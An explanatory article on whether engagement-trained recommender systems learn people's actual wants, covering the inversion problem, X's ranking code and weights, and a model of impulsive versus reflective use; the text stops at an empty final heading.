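# Do recommender systems learn what people want, or only what makes them respond?

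## What is the difference between predicting behaviour and modelling a person?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a particular person, and in what order, from a stock too large for anyone to look through. Recommender systems fill social media feeds, line up the next song or video, choose news stories and suggest things to buy, usually without the person typing a query. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) trace them to the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s. Most still work by finding patterns across users, such as that people who liked one item also liked another.

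Recommender systems learn mostly from engagement, meaning recorded responses to content such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and session length. With enough of these records, a system gets good at predicting future responses. Computer scientists, economists, psychologists and philosophers have all asked how much the system learns from this about what people want.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), a paper written for psychologists, describes a "smart pantry" whose maker promises that it will learn the owner's preferences by tracking what the household eats, and restock accordingly. In most ways it works. The milk never runs out, and occasionally a sample arrives of a food the owner had never heard of and turns out to like. But the owner eats any Doritos within sight, knows it, and has long managed the weakness by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry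 detects that the bags empty quickly, so it orders larger bags and then more of them, until the owner is eating far more crisps than they want to and partly wants someone to take the pantry away.

The pantry correctly predicted that the owner would eat the large bags it stocked, but it was a mistake to infer that the owner preferred them. Greed does not explain this mistake, because Kleinberg et al. stipulate that the maker sells the pantry like any other appliance, so it profits only if owners stay pleased enough to buy another or tell their friends. The inference relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that a person's choices show what the person prefers. Kleinberg et al. credit an early statement of this idea to Paul Samuelson in 1938.

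Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that online platforms take the same step. They compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the bowl would be moved away. Refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad. In both cases the host means well and sees an empty bowl.

### Two kinds of model

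A behaviour model predicts what a person will do next, and the only test of it is how often it is right. It can be a table of frequencies or a huge neural network. A model of the person treats wants, beliefs, habits and circumstances as separate causes of behaviour, so someone can use it to explain why the person acted. A model can be built this way and still be wrong about all of those causes.

In familiar conditions, a model of behaviour and a model of the person can be impossible to tell apart by their predictions. Suppose the pantry has records of a hundred evenings with a large bag of crisps on the counter, and the owner ate from it on ninety of them. The behaviour model forecasts a 90% chance that the owner will do so tomorrow. The model of the person might say that the owner likes crisps moderately, has a strong habit of eating whatever is in reach, and would buy small bags if planning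 ahead. Fitted to the same evenings, it also gives 90%. The two models would predict another hundred evenings with the bag on the counter equally well.

Then somebody moves the crisps to a high shelf in the garage. The behaviour model has no evenings like this one to go on, so it carries the 90% forward or falls back on whatever in its records looks nearest. The model of the person gives a definite answer, a sharp drop, because the habit needs a bag in reach. Or the owner fills in next week's order on a Sunday, after lunch. Past consumption points to large bags, and the model of the person points to a few small ones. A rival model of the person, in which the owner simply adores crisps, would also have given 90% on the counter, but it predicts a walk to the garage and a big Sunday order. So a change of conditions tests rival accounts of the person against each other as well. (If the pantry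 had records of bags in many different places, the behaviour model would have learned about distance too. The trouble starts where the records stop.)

*Effect of snack-food proximity on intake in general population samples* reports an experiment with 123 participants in each condition. When the bowl stood near them, 70.7% took some of the snack, compared with 57.7% when it stood further away. The average amount taken did not differ reliably. A model fitted only to near bowls would have overestimated the share of people who took the snack from further away by 13 percentage points. The extra people who took the snack when it was near may still have wanted it. A defender of revealed preference can say that they wanted it enough to reach a short way but no further. The experiment does show that the 70.7% figure reflects both appetite and the position of the bowl.

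Choices made in advance are harder to reconcile with that defence, because the food on offer stays the same and only the moment of choosing changes. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose between fruit and junk food to receive in a week. When the same people chose again on the spot a week later, they picked the healthy snack less often than they had in advance, according to the review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?* found a smaller effect in lunch orders, with meals ordered in advance containing about 100 fewer calories, roughly ten percent, than meals ordered to eat at once. In another study by the same researchers, which imposed a delay on some orders, the drop was about five percent and only marginally significant. *Opportunities and barriers for smaller portions in food service* cites a finding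 that people also choose more highbrow films for two days ahead than for tonight.

An advance choice does not necessarily show what a person truly wants, because it also depends on their state when they make it. Read and van Leeuwen found that how hungry participants were when they chose affected what they picked for the following week. Offering people the chance to commit to a choice is a better way to find out which of their choices they endorse. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019) ran field experiments in two home grocery delivery programmes and found substantial gaps between advance and immediate choices. They then let people commit to their advance choice, and around half did. People with larger gaps were less likely to commit, which Sadoff and colleagues interpreted as a sign that those with the worst self-control problems are less aware of them.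 Some of those who declined may just have wanted to keep their options open.

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues give a higher-stakes example involving retirement savings. If workers save more when contributions come out of future raises than out of present pay, an algorithm trained on records of saving from raises will infer that people prefer to save a lot. One trained on records of saving from present pay will infer that they prefer to save little, even if the workers are the same people.

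### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. call a task an inversion problem when its real target is a mental state that no data record directly, so someone has to infer it from behaviour. They explain the name with the example of a submarine commander who has no windows, only a list of how long each pulse of sound took to return. To turn a time into a distance, the commander multiplies it by the speed of sound and divides by two, because the pulse travels out and back. At 1,500 metres a second, a typical speed in seawater, an echo after two seconds puts the object 1,500 metres away. But the speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, and at 1,450 metres a second the same echo puts the object 1,450 metres away. The commander has to get the speed from a theory of how sound travels, because the list contains only times. Inverting means running that theory backwards, from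 the effect to its cause.

In recommender systems, a user's state of mind causes a click, and inferring that state from the click requires a theory from psychology. Kleinberg et al. think people overlook this because behavioural data seem to need no interpretation. A sonar echo time is clearly not a picture of the sea floor, but a click on a cookery video is easily taken to mean that the user likes cookery videos.

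A single record of behaviour can have many explanations. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, lists several for a person who scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have merely caught their eye, and they may have no preference either way, or think the whole genre a waste of time and prefer to see something else. They may have hate-watched it, or not watched it at all because their spouse had started talking to them. The log shows the same twelve seconds in every case. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) adds two more examples of ambiguous behaviour: angry replies, and clicks made only to find out more about an item.

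Kleinberg et al. argue that more behavioural data is not enough, because it improves predictions of behaviour without clarifying how that behaviour relates to a person's mental state. Baseball provides an example where the truth is written down. The rule book defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, as a rectangle. In practice, umpires call strikes over an irregular oval that is shorter and wider than the rectangle. An algorithm trained on their calls would learn the oval, and a million more pitches would make its outline of the oval more precise without recovering the rectangle.

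In most cases, there is no independent record of the truth to check a prediction against. Developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train their programs on radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's actual condition is rarely recorded. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, according to work cited by Kleinberg et al., so a program that gets better at predicting diagnoses also gets better at reproducing tired radiologists' mistakes. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) points out a similar gap in recommender research, where widely used datasets such as MIND and KuaiRec contain rich logs of interactions but no ground truth about users' psychology or attitudes.

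Survey data can help where more behavioural data cannot. Kleinberg et al. suggest asking a modest sample of people what they want, in ways that elicit considered answers, and using those answers to learn how behaviour relates to wants for similar people and items. If fifty-year-old pantry owners regret the Doritos and eighteen-year-old athletes do not much mind, the pantry can apply that rule to owners who were not surveyed, as long as the relationship between behaviour and wants stays stable.

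Kleinberg et al. distinguish inversion from the familiar engineering problem of balancing several objectives. Engineers may confuse the two because both can end in a weighted sum. A route planner that trades distance against fuel consumption has data on both, and the only question is how much weight to give each. In an inversion problem, the data don't include the thing that matters. A feed that balances clicks, shares and watch time makes a trade-off among behaviours, but it still has no record of whether the person was glad to have seen the post.

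Recording several behaviours is still useful if a theory links each one to a state of mind. Clicking is more automatic than finishing an article or writing a comment. Where quick and slow responses to a type of content diverge, the quick ones are probably a poor guide to what people want from it. An audit of Facebook's feed found roughly this kind of bias against posts by friends from other ethnic groups. Giving slower behaviours more weight could reduce the bias, but Kleinberg et al. argue that it would not remove it, because even the most deliberate action in the log falls short of what the person would choose on reflection. In their view, closing that gap means extrapolating beyond the data, which requires an explicit mathematical model of how automatic behaviour works. They acknowledge that psychology mostly lacks such models and can usually predict the direction of an effect but seldom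 its size.

Partial inversion can still be useful, as search engines show. People click more often on results near the top of the page, even when better answers are lower down. Researchers measured this position bias with eye-tracking, which led to ranking algorithms that allow for it when interpreting clicks. These algorithms model one aspect of how people read a results page, but very little else about their minds.

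### Three things that "wanting" can mean

Even with a perfect method of inversion, a researcher would need to specify which mental state to look for, because "what a person wants" is ambiguous. It can mean the momentary urge to reach into the open bag or watch the next clip. It can mean how satisfied the person feels after eating or watching. It can also mean considered preference, which is what the person would choose with time to think, adequate information and self-control. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" in something close to this last sense, and they admit in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

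A person's urge, considered preference and eventual satisfaction can differ. Suppose a viewer has a subtitled drama on the watch list and a reality show on the home screen. The viewer has an urge to watch the reality show but, judging by the list, would prefer the drama on reflection. Either could prove more satisfying, because the drama may be a slog and the reality show may be pleasant. Morewedge and colleagues report that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow titles that the algorithm recommends, many of which they enjoy in the moment. A considered preference is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of satisfaction, and vice versa.

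The evidence for each kind of wanting also differs. Clicks and watch time follow the urge most closely. Ratings given after the fact record satisfaction, and *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of how well people forecast their own film ratings, treats a recommender's purpose as predicting how a person will react to an item they have not yet seen. Considered preference shows, if anywhere, in choices made in advance, in limits people set on themselves, and in stated preferences, which are what people say they want in surveys, interviews or written instructions. A stated preference is evidence about wanting and should not count as another kind of it. People can state an urge or misremember how satisfied they were, and philosophers and economists have long disputed whether statements or choices deserve more trust.

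So a system might learn one of these and miss the others. A video service could have a model of a person that covers only what makes them respond. It could correctly work out which thumbnails, at which hour, cause a particular viewer to want to keep watching, without learning whether the viewer is pleased the next morning.

Which sense of wanting should count is not a technical question. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) present the disagreement as a fictional meeting at a technology company. One executive would combine engagement with an occasional prompt asking users whether they are doing what they most want to do. Another would minimise the regret users feel when they look back on their activity. A third objects that regret is misleading, since someone who regrets one life might have regretted the alternative more. No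 option is neutral, because continuing to optimise for engagement alone also means choosing a sense of wanting.

### When prediction is enough

Everything above assumes that the system is meant to serve what people want. If the goal is engagement itself, there is no need to infer wants from behaviour. The logs already record engagement, so the best tool is whatever predicts it best. Kleinberg et al. explicitly concede this.

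The first of those fictional executives defends a more generous form of the position. He argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm got it right, and if they tire of cats they will stop and the algorithm will show them fewer. In his view, it is not for a designer to decide which of a person's desires should prevail. Some evidence favours him. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop of platform staff and academics, reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, the rate at which people actively choose to use a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months. Opening an app tomorrow looks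 more like a decision than letting the next clip play, and even in the model behind the party host, the deliberate self decides whether to visit the platform at all. Retention may therefore be evidence of considered preference, though how strong depends on how much people return out of habit.

The concession covers only operators whose goal is engagement, and few describe their goal that way. Designers have classically framed their task as finding "relevant" items for each user, according to *What are you optimizing for?* (2021). Calling an item relevant to someone makes a claim about that person, much like the pantry maker's promise, and predicting clicks well does not establish that claim. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this mismatch functional misalignment. The system does exactly what its designers optimised it to do, which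 is to predict observable behaviour, but the human goals those predictions were meant to serve go unmet.

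## What are recommender systems trained to predict?

Engineers define a recommender system's goal with two formulas. The training loss measures how far the system's predictions were from what people later did, and the ranking score uses those predictions to order items. Both formulas can be computed without a term for what a person wants.

Most platforms keep the details private, but X, formerly Twitter, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, updated it in 2025 and released a newer system in 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed to its sources. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) rebuilt the 2023 version as a simulation.

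### From a record of actions to a feed

Suppose a woman opens X's For You feed. X has a record of her actions, such as posts she liked, threads she replied to and a video she watched to the end. A neural network converts this record into a vector, a list of numbers. *Deliberate Latent Reasoning for Sequential Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of doing this. Each item has its own vector, and the network adds numbers that mark the item's place in the history. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then combines the sequence, and its output vector at the last position represents the user.

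Meanwhile, the software collects candidate posts. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code gathers about 1,700, some from accounts the woman follows and others from strangers whose posts resemble things she has responded to. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that she has already seen. A ranking model then estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, including the chances that she will like it, reply to it or repost it.

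The model gets these probabilities from old records. During training, engineers show it the early part of a person's history, hide the next action and have the model guess. For a model that predicts the next item, Zhang and colleagues give the loss as

loss = −log [ exp(h · e₊) / Σᵢ exp(h · eᵢ) ]

Here h is the person's vector, e₊ is the vector of the item the person chose next, and the sum runs over every item i in the catalogue. The product h · e is large when the two vectors point the same way. Taking exponentials and dividing by the total turns the products into probabilities that add up to one, so the fraction is the probability the model gave to the item the person chose. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.61 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the average loss over many guesses. Models that predict likes and replies separately typically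 have a loss for each response, which also depends on how much probability the model gave to what happened.

The loss does not depend on why a person acted. Correctly predicting a click on a post lowers the loss by the same amount whether the person was glad they clicked or wished they hadn't.

Next, the system combines the probabilities for each post into one ranking score, sorts the posts by it, and makes a few adjustments. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to read the code that X released in August 2026, describes an adjustment that stops a single account from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Another adjustment reduces the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow to 75%. According to the blog post, the system starts with a few thousand candidates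 and shows the viewer about 35.

As the woman scrolls, X logs what she does. Those records become training data, and the process repeats. The log contains only her responses to posts the system showed her, so it lacks data on how she would have responded to the others. The 2026 code compensates slightly by occasionally moving a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place.

### The same predictions in a different order

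The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is the weight the platform gives to that response. Suppose a system predicts only likes and replies, and is choosing between two items for the same person. Item A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply. Item B has a 0.25 chance of a like and a 0.002 chance of a reply.

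If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and B scores 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27, so A goes first. If the platform cuts the reply weight to 5, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.26, so B goes first. The order switches at a reply weight of about 8.3. The platform changed the order by valuing replies less, while all four probabilities stayed the same and the system learned nothing new about the person.

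Li and Gao make the same distinction in X's code. They describe estimating how a user would react as a forecasting task, and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". Some of X's judgments have had little to do with the viewer. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code boosted authors with the blue checkmark, which anyone can buy through a subscription. It multiplied their scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input.

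X has also given conversation extra weight in its ranking. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, cites a reading of the 2023 documentation in which a reply that the post's author answered had 75 times the weight of a retweet. In the 2026 code, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 when the post is original and the viewer and author follow each other. A friend's holiday photo gains very little from this if the model predicts that the viewer won't reply, even if the viewer would enjoy seeing it.

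A change of weights can leave the feed almost unchanged. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. Li and Gao tried the new weights in their simulation, which they had calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. The rank correlation between the old and new orders of posts was 0.995, where 1 means identical. Item A also still ranks above item B. With X's weight of 0.5 on a like, A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.15 under the old reply weight, compared with 0.15 and 0.135 under the new one.

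The weights also don't show directly how much a platform cares about each response. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. This doesn't mean that one report cancels out 468 likes, as people have claimed, because the weights are multiplied by predicted probabilities, and reports are very rare. If a viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.023 points, about what it would gain if the chance of a like rose by five percentage points. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, comments in the code explain that the weights allow for how common each action is. A large weight can therefore mean that X cares a lot about a response, that the response is rare, or both.

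Li and Gao object mainly to adding the predicted responses together. In a weighted sum, more of one response can make up for less of any other at a fixed rate, which they call engagement fungibility. A post that is expected to get almost no replies can still rank at the top if it is expected to get enough likes. They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as slower, more thoughtful ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the combined replies, reposts and quotes when the post linked to a low-credibility source, and 46.4% when it linked to a high-credibility source.

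One proposed gate scales down a post's score when its predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold. In a simulation, a strict setting reduced the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts by about 8%, while the posts in the top tenth of the ranking stayed the same. The gate uses the same predictions that X's ranker already makes, and it assumes that replying takes thought and liking does not. That assumption is plausible on average, but the gate would count a furious reply as thoughtful.

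### What platforms predict now

X has not always disclosed which of the predicted responses it rewards. It published weights with its 2023 code, but Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 release that all defaulted to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the August 2026 release included the weights. X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

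PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists the 15 responses that the January 2026 version predicted. Ten are signs of interest: a like, a reply, a repost, a quote, a click, a click on the author's profile, a video view, opening a photo, sharing the post and following the author. Another is dwell time, which is how long the person stays on the post. The four negative responses are marking the post "not interested", reporting it, muting the author and blocking the author. By August the list had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, including copying the link and sending the post in a private message. Each predicted second of dwell time adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. The model also predicts whether the person will dwell at all, but that prediction has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the order of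 posts.

The "Not interested" button comes closest to a statement of what the person wants. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because it let people improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they disliked. But the model predicts whether someone will press the button, and many people who would rather not see a post presumably just scroll past it.

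These are also all predictions about single posts. X describes its 2026 ranking model, Phoenix, as a transformer based on Grok that predicts engagement probabilities "for each post", and the code prevents candidate posts from influencing one another's scores. This lets the system store scores and reuse them. But people also want things from a session as a whole. Someone may want to read news for fifteen minutes before work and then stop. They might happily read each post, and the probabilities for individual posts would not include their wish to stop. The rules that spread authors and topics through the feed do act on the feed as a whole, but designers wrote them, and they apply to everyone.

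Shopping apps use much the same methods to predict a different set of actions. *ReaSeq* (TaoRank Team, 2025) describes the ranking system on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app with hundreds of millions of users. The system feeds each shopper's logged history into a model that predicts clicks. The team complain that the logs omit what people do on other apps, what they do offline, and new interests picked up from social trends. Their remedy is to have a language model add actions that the shopper might plausibly have taken but that the log does not contain.

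This is one version of a generative approach, in which a model produces the next actions or items much as a chatbot produces the next words. *HORIZON* (Goel, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) tests another version. A language model uses someone's purchase history to describe the next ten items the person is likely to choose, and a search of the catalogue then finds products that match the descriptions. Large platforms are moving this way. On Meta's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company was merging language models with the systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer).

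A recommender built on a language model can use knowledge that click logs lack. It can infer that someone who bought a tent and a stove may be planning a camping trip, even if few shoppers have bought that exact pair. This could give the system a richer representation of the person, though experiments are needed to show what the vectors inside such models contain. But a model trained to continue sequences of actions is still scored on how accurately it continues them, so if a habit predicts the next action better than a want does, the model can be expected to learn the habit.

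### Survey answers and return visits

Platforms can record more than engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that X's 2026 code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey. This does not show that the answers affect the ranking, but a platform can easily use them that way. It can ask a small share of users a question such as "Was this post worth your time?", train a model to predict the answers from the same histories it uses to predict likes, and add the predicted answer to the ranking score with its own weight.

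Suppose the survey model predicts a 30% chance of a yes for item A and a 60% chance for item B, and the platform gives a yes a weight of 1. With the original weights of 1 for likes and 10 for replies, A's score rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and B's rises from 0.27 to 0.87. B overtakes A again, as it did when the platform cut the reply weight. The reason is better this time, because the change comes from new information about how people judge the two items rather than from a new decision about what replies are worth.

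A model trained to predict survey answers is close to the survey that Kleinberg et al. recommended for the pantry, but it is still a model of a response. Most people never see the survey, so the system predicts their answers from how people who behave similarly answered. If people who are fed up with the app also ignore its surveys, the predictions will overstate how satisfied users are. The training loss also treats every answer as true, so somebody who taps "yes" to get rid of the box counts the same as somebody who means it.

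Despite its faults, a survey answer can be much more informative than a like, because it answers the question the platform wanted to ask. A like might mean approval, politeness to a friend or a bookmark for later.

Platforms can measure return visits without a survey, because their logs record who came back. Engineers can label each session by whether the person opened the app again within, for example, a day, and train a model to predict the label. It is hard to tell from this label how any one post affected the person's return. If someone saw 35 posts on Monday and came back on Tuesday, all 35 share the same label, and the reason for the return may have been a message from a friend. A platform needs data from many sessions to tell which kinds of post bring people back.

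The main argument for predicting return visits is that they look more like decisions than clicks do, although how much a return reveals depends on what one assumes about habit. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that ranking by predicted engagement itself increases retention. A rise in return visits after a change to the ranking therefore does not alone show that the system has started to serve considered preferences, since a better predictor of clicks might have produced the same rise.

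### When a vector gets the name "preference"

Researchers usually describe their models as doing more than predicting responses. Zhang and colleagues write that standard models "represent user preferences using the last hidden state of the sequence". A hidden state is a vector inside the network, the same h that appears in the training loss. Their own system cuts a person's history into stretches and uses the hidden state at the end of each stretch to summarize the person's preference in that period. Calling these vectors preferences is the researchers' interpretation, since training never compares them with a preference measured in some other way.

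The same system also does what the researchers call reasoning, in which the network feeds its output back into itself several times before it recommends anything. The researchers wanted to find the best number of passes for each person. They define the "optimal" pass as the one whose vector is closest to the item the person chose next, and they train the final pass to imitate it. The pass that best predicts the choice therefore counts as optimal even if the person later regretted it.

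"Preference" has an established meaning in economics, where those who accept revealed preference use it for whatever explains people's choices. This technical use does no harm among people who remember the definition, but it causes trouble when writers move from a result about choices to a claim about understanding people. The usual tests make that step easy to miss.

Before deployment, researchers usually hold back the last item in each person's history and check whether the model ranks it highly. Goel and colleagues argue that this practice rewards models for learning which items go together, when the aim should be a "holistic understanding of user preferences". They also point out that it can leak information from the future into training. Their considerably harder replacement merges Amazon reviews from every product category into histories for about 54 million users. It tests models on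 people they have never seen and on purchases made after the training period ends. One well-known model, BERT4Rec, did much worse on unfamiliar people, and language models did not consistently beat specialised ones.

These tests do change the conditions, and a model that still predicts well has learned more lasting patterns than one that doesn't. But the correct answer is still the next item in the record. The formal definition of the task doesn't include whether the buyer liked the item, even though the data come from reviews. A model could therefore pass every one of these tests without being able to distinguish a satisfied customer from one who returned the item.

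Once a system is live, engineers run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old one and compare the results. On Taobao, *ReaSeq* increased clicks and views of product pages by more than 6%, orders by more than 2.9% and the total value of sales by more than 2.5%. The TaoRank Team conclude that their approach helps models "to deeply model the user interests". That may well explain the gains, since part of the system draws on shoppers' search queries, which state what they are looking for, and a system that can identify that someone wants a comfortable shoe for commuting ought to sell more shoes. But a system that had only become better at showing people products when their self-control was low would also have sold more, and none of the four measures would distinguish between these explanations.

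Suppose the smart pantry's engineers label one of its vectors "snack preference". The vector accurately predicts how many crisps each household eats in a month of held-back records. In an A/B test, the half of the households that receive the bags it recommends eat more crisps than the other half. By the usual standards, the model of snack preferences has passed both tests, but an owner who wanted the crisps out of the house but still ate them would have produced the same results.

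Held-out clicks and A/B tests on engagement can reveal a want the system has missed only if that want changes the measured responses during the test period. The owner may get fed up and send the pantry back, which a long enough test that tracked returns would detect. But if the owner keeps the pantry and quietly wishes it would stop, both tests will count this as a success.

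## Can a person's wants be recovered from behaviour alone?

The pantry's engineers might answer that the number of bags a household empties in a month is a crude measure, and that a cleverer analysis of everything the household does might show that the owner wants the crisps gone. Several researchers have treated this problem mathematically, by writing down a rule for how wants produce behaviour and asking whether an observer could use it to infer the wants from the behaviour. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Whether wants are identifiable depends mostly on the assumptions.

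### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed whose operators mean well, so advertising can't explain what goes wrong. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all.

The user sees items one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Watching an item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, worth W, so the net gain is v − W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, called the span. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items in that session are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. This probability measures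 moreishness, the tendency of content to make a person take one more item whether or not they still want to.

Two short equations give the average length of a session. Let L be the expected number of items up to the point where the reflective self has had enough. The user consumes one item and, with probability q, is back where they started, so L = 1 + qL, which gives L = 1/(1 − q). Let M be the expected number of items after that point. With probability p the user takes one more and is again in the same position, so M = p(1 + M), which gives M = p/(1 − p). Adding them up,

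session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item brings v − W, and each unwanted one costs W. User value, which is how much good the session does the person by their own considered preference, is therefore

user value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If this is negative, the reflective self keeps the user off the app, and both quantities are zero. The formula counts only the reflective self's gains and losses, which not everyone would accept as the measure of what is good for a person.

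With W = 1 and v = 2, feed A has q = 0.8 and p = 0.8, and feed B has q = 8/9 and p = 0. Feed A's user wants five items on average and then watches four more that they don't want. The five add 1 each and the four subtract 1 each, so the session is worth 1. Feed B's user wants and watches nine items on average, for a value of 9. Sessions average nine items in both feeds, so a platform that judges feeds by average session length would rate them the same.

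An analyst who knew that the model was right could still tell these two feeds apart, because their session lengths are spread differently around the average. Only 4% of sessions in feed A end after one item, compared with 11% in feed B. But other pairs of feeds have identical distributions of session lengths. The length of a session is the sum of two independent waiting times, one set by q and the other by p, minus one, so swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution. Suppose v is 4. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user on average wants five items and watches one more, for a value of 14. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the user on average wants two and watches four more, for a value of 2. Sessions average six items in both feeds, and each length is as common in one feed as in the other, so no amount of data on session lengths would reveal which feed the platform was running.

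If the engineers gradually make feed A's items more moreish, keeping q at 0.8 and v at 2, the average session grows from nine items to ten by the time p reaches 5/6. Five of those ten items are wanted and five unwanted, and user value has fallen to zero. Every A/B test along the way has looked like an improvement. If p rises any further, opening the app would leave the user worse off, so they quit, and session length drops from ten to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a value of zero.

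This user quits at the right moment because the model assumes people can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Someone too optimistic about their self-control would presumably stay even when the visit wasn't worth it, and the platform would get no warning. The model also treats items as interchangeable draws from one pool and leaves out habits that build up over time. Its results don't depend on interest ending at random, since Kleinberg and colleagues get similar behaviour when interest fades steadily.

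### When engagement and value rise together

Platforms can't set p, q or v directly. They choose features they can observe, such as an item's topic or format, and each choice results in some combination of the three hidden quantities. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. When a platform changes its feed, it moves between these combinations without being able to see them.

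Session length and user value rise together if no content is moreish and better videos raise both the span and the value per item. But many changes affect both moreishness and value. A funnier clip, for example, may be harder to stop watching and also more enjoyable to the reflective self. The table uses q = 0.8 and W = 1 to compare moreishness that adds nothing to an item's value with moreishness that comes with some extra value.

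| Moreishness p | Average session | User value if v stays at 2 | User value if v = 2 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 1 | 4.2 |
| 5/6 | 10 items | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | none | user stays away | user stays away |

When value rises with moreishness (p), the user benefits from increases in p up to 0.5 and loses from increases beyond that. Sessions get longer throughout, so the platform can't tell from session length when the user starts to lose.

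Judging by session length can also lead a platform away from a better feed. When a platform mixes two sources of content, the mixture's p, q and v are the averages of the two sources' values, weighted by how often each source appears. A half-and-half mixture of feeds A and B has p = 0.4 and q of about 0.84, which gives sessions of 7.1 items, shorter than either feed produces alone. If a platform switched from feed A to this mixture, sessions would shrink even though user value would rise from 1 to 5.8. A platform that judged the experiment by session length would cancel it, and would never discover that feed B alone produces sessions as long as feed A's and gives the user nine times as much value.

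Interface design also affects moreishness. Autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to step in. Kleinberg and colleagues also study a version in which the user picks the next video from a set of thumbnails, any of which might catch the impulsive self. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 41%. More thumbnails also give the reflective self a better choice, so adding some may help the user. The number that maximises session length tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception.

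They also prove that if the most engaging feed on a manifold is not the most valuable one, then either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second can happen even to a user with perfect self-control. For example, someone with a dripping tap would rather watch one short video than ten that each contain part of the answer. With p = 0, a feed with q = 0.8 and v = 2 gives sessions of five items worth 5 in total, while a feed with q = 0.9 and v = 1.3 gives sessions of ten items worth 3 in total.

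Engagement is a reasonable guide to what users want if a platform's content is never very moreish and is all similarly valuable. Suppose that moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.05, that value, v, always stays within 0.05 of 2, and that sessions on the best possible feed average five items. If the platform then chooses the most engaging feed, the user loses at most about 0.6 of a possible value of about 5. A platform would need data other than session lengths, such as surveys or responses to suggested breaks, to find out whether its content meets these conditions.

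### Users who always choose well

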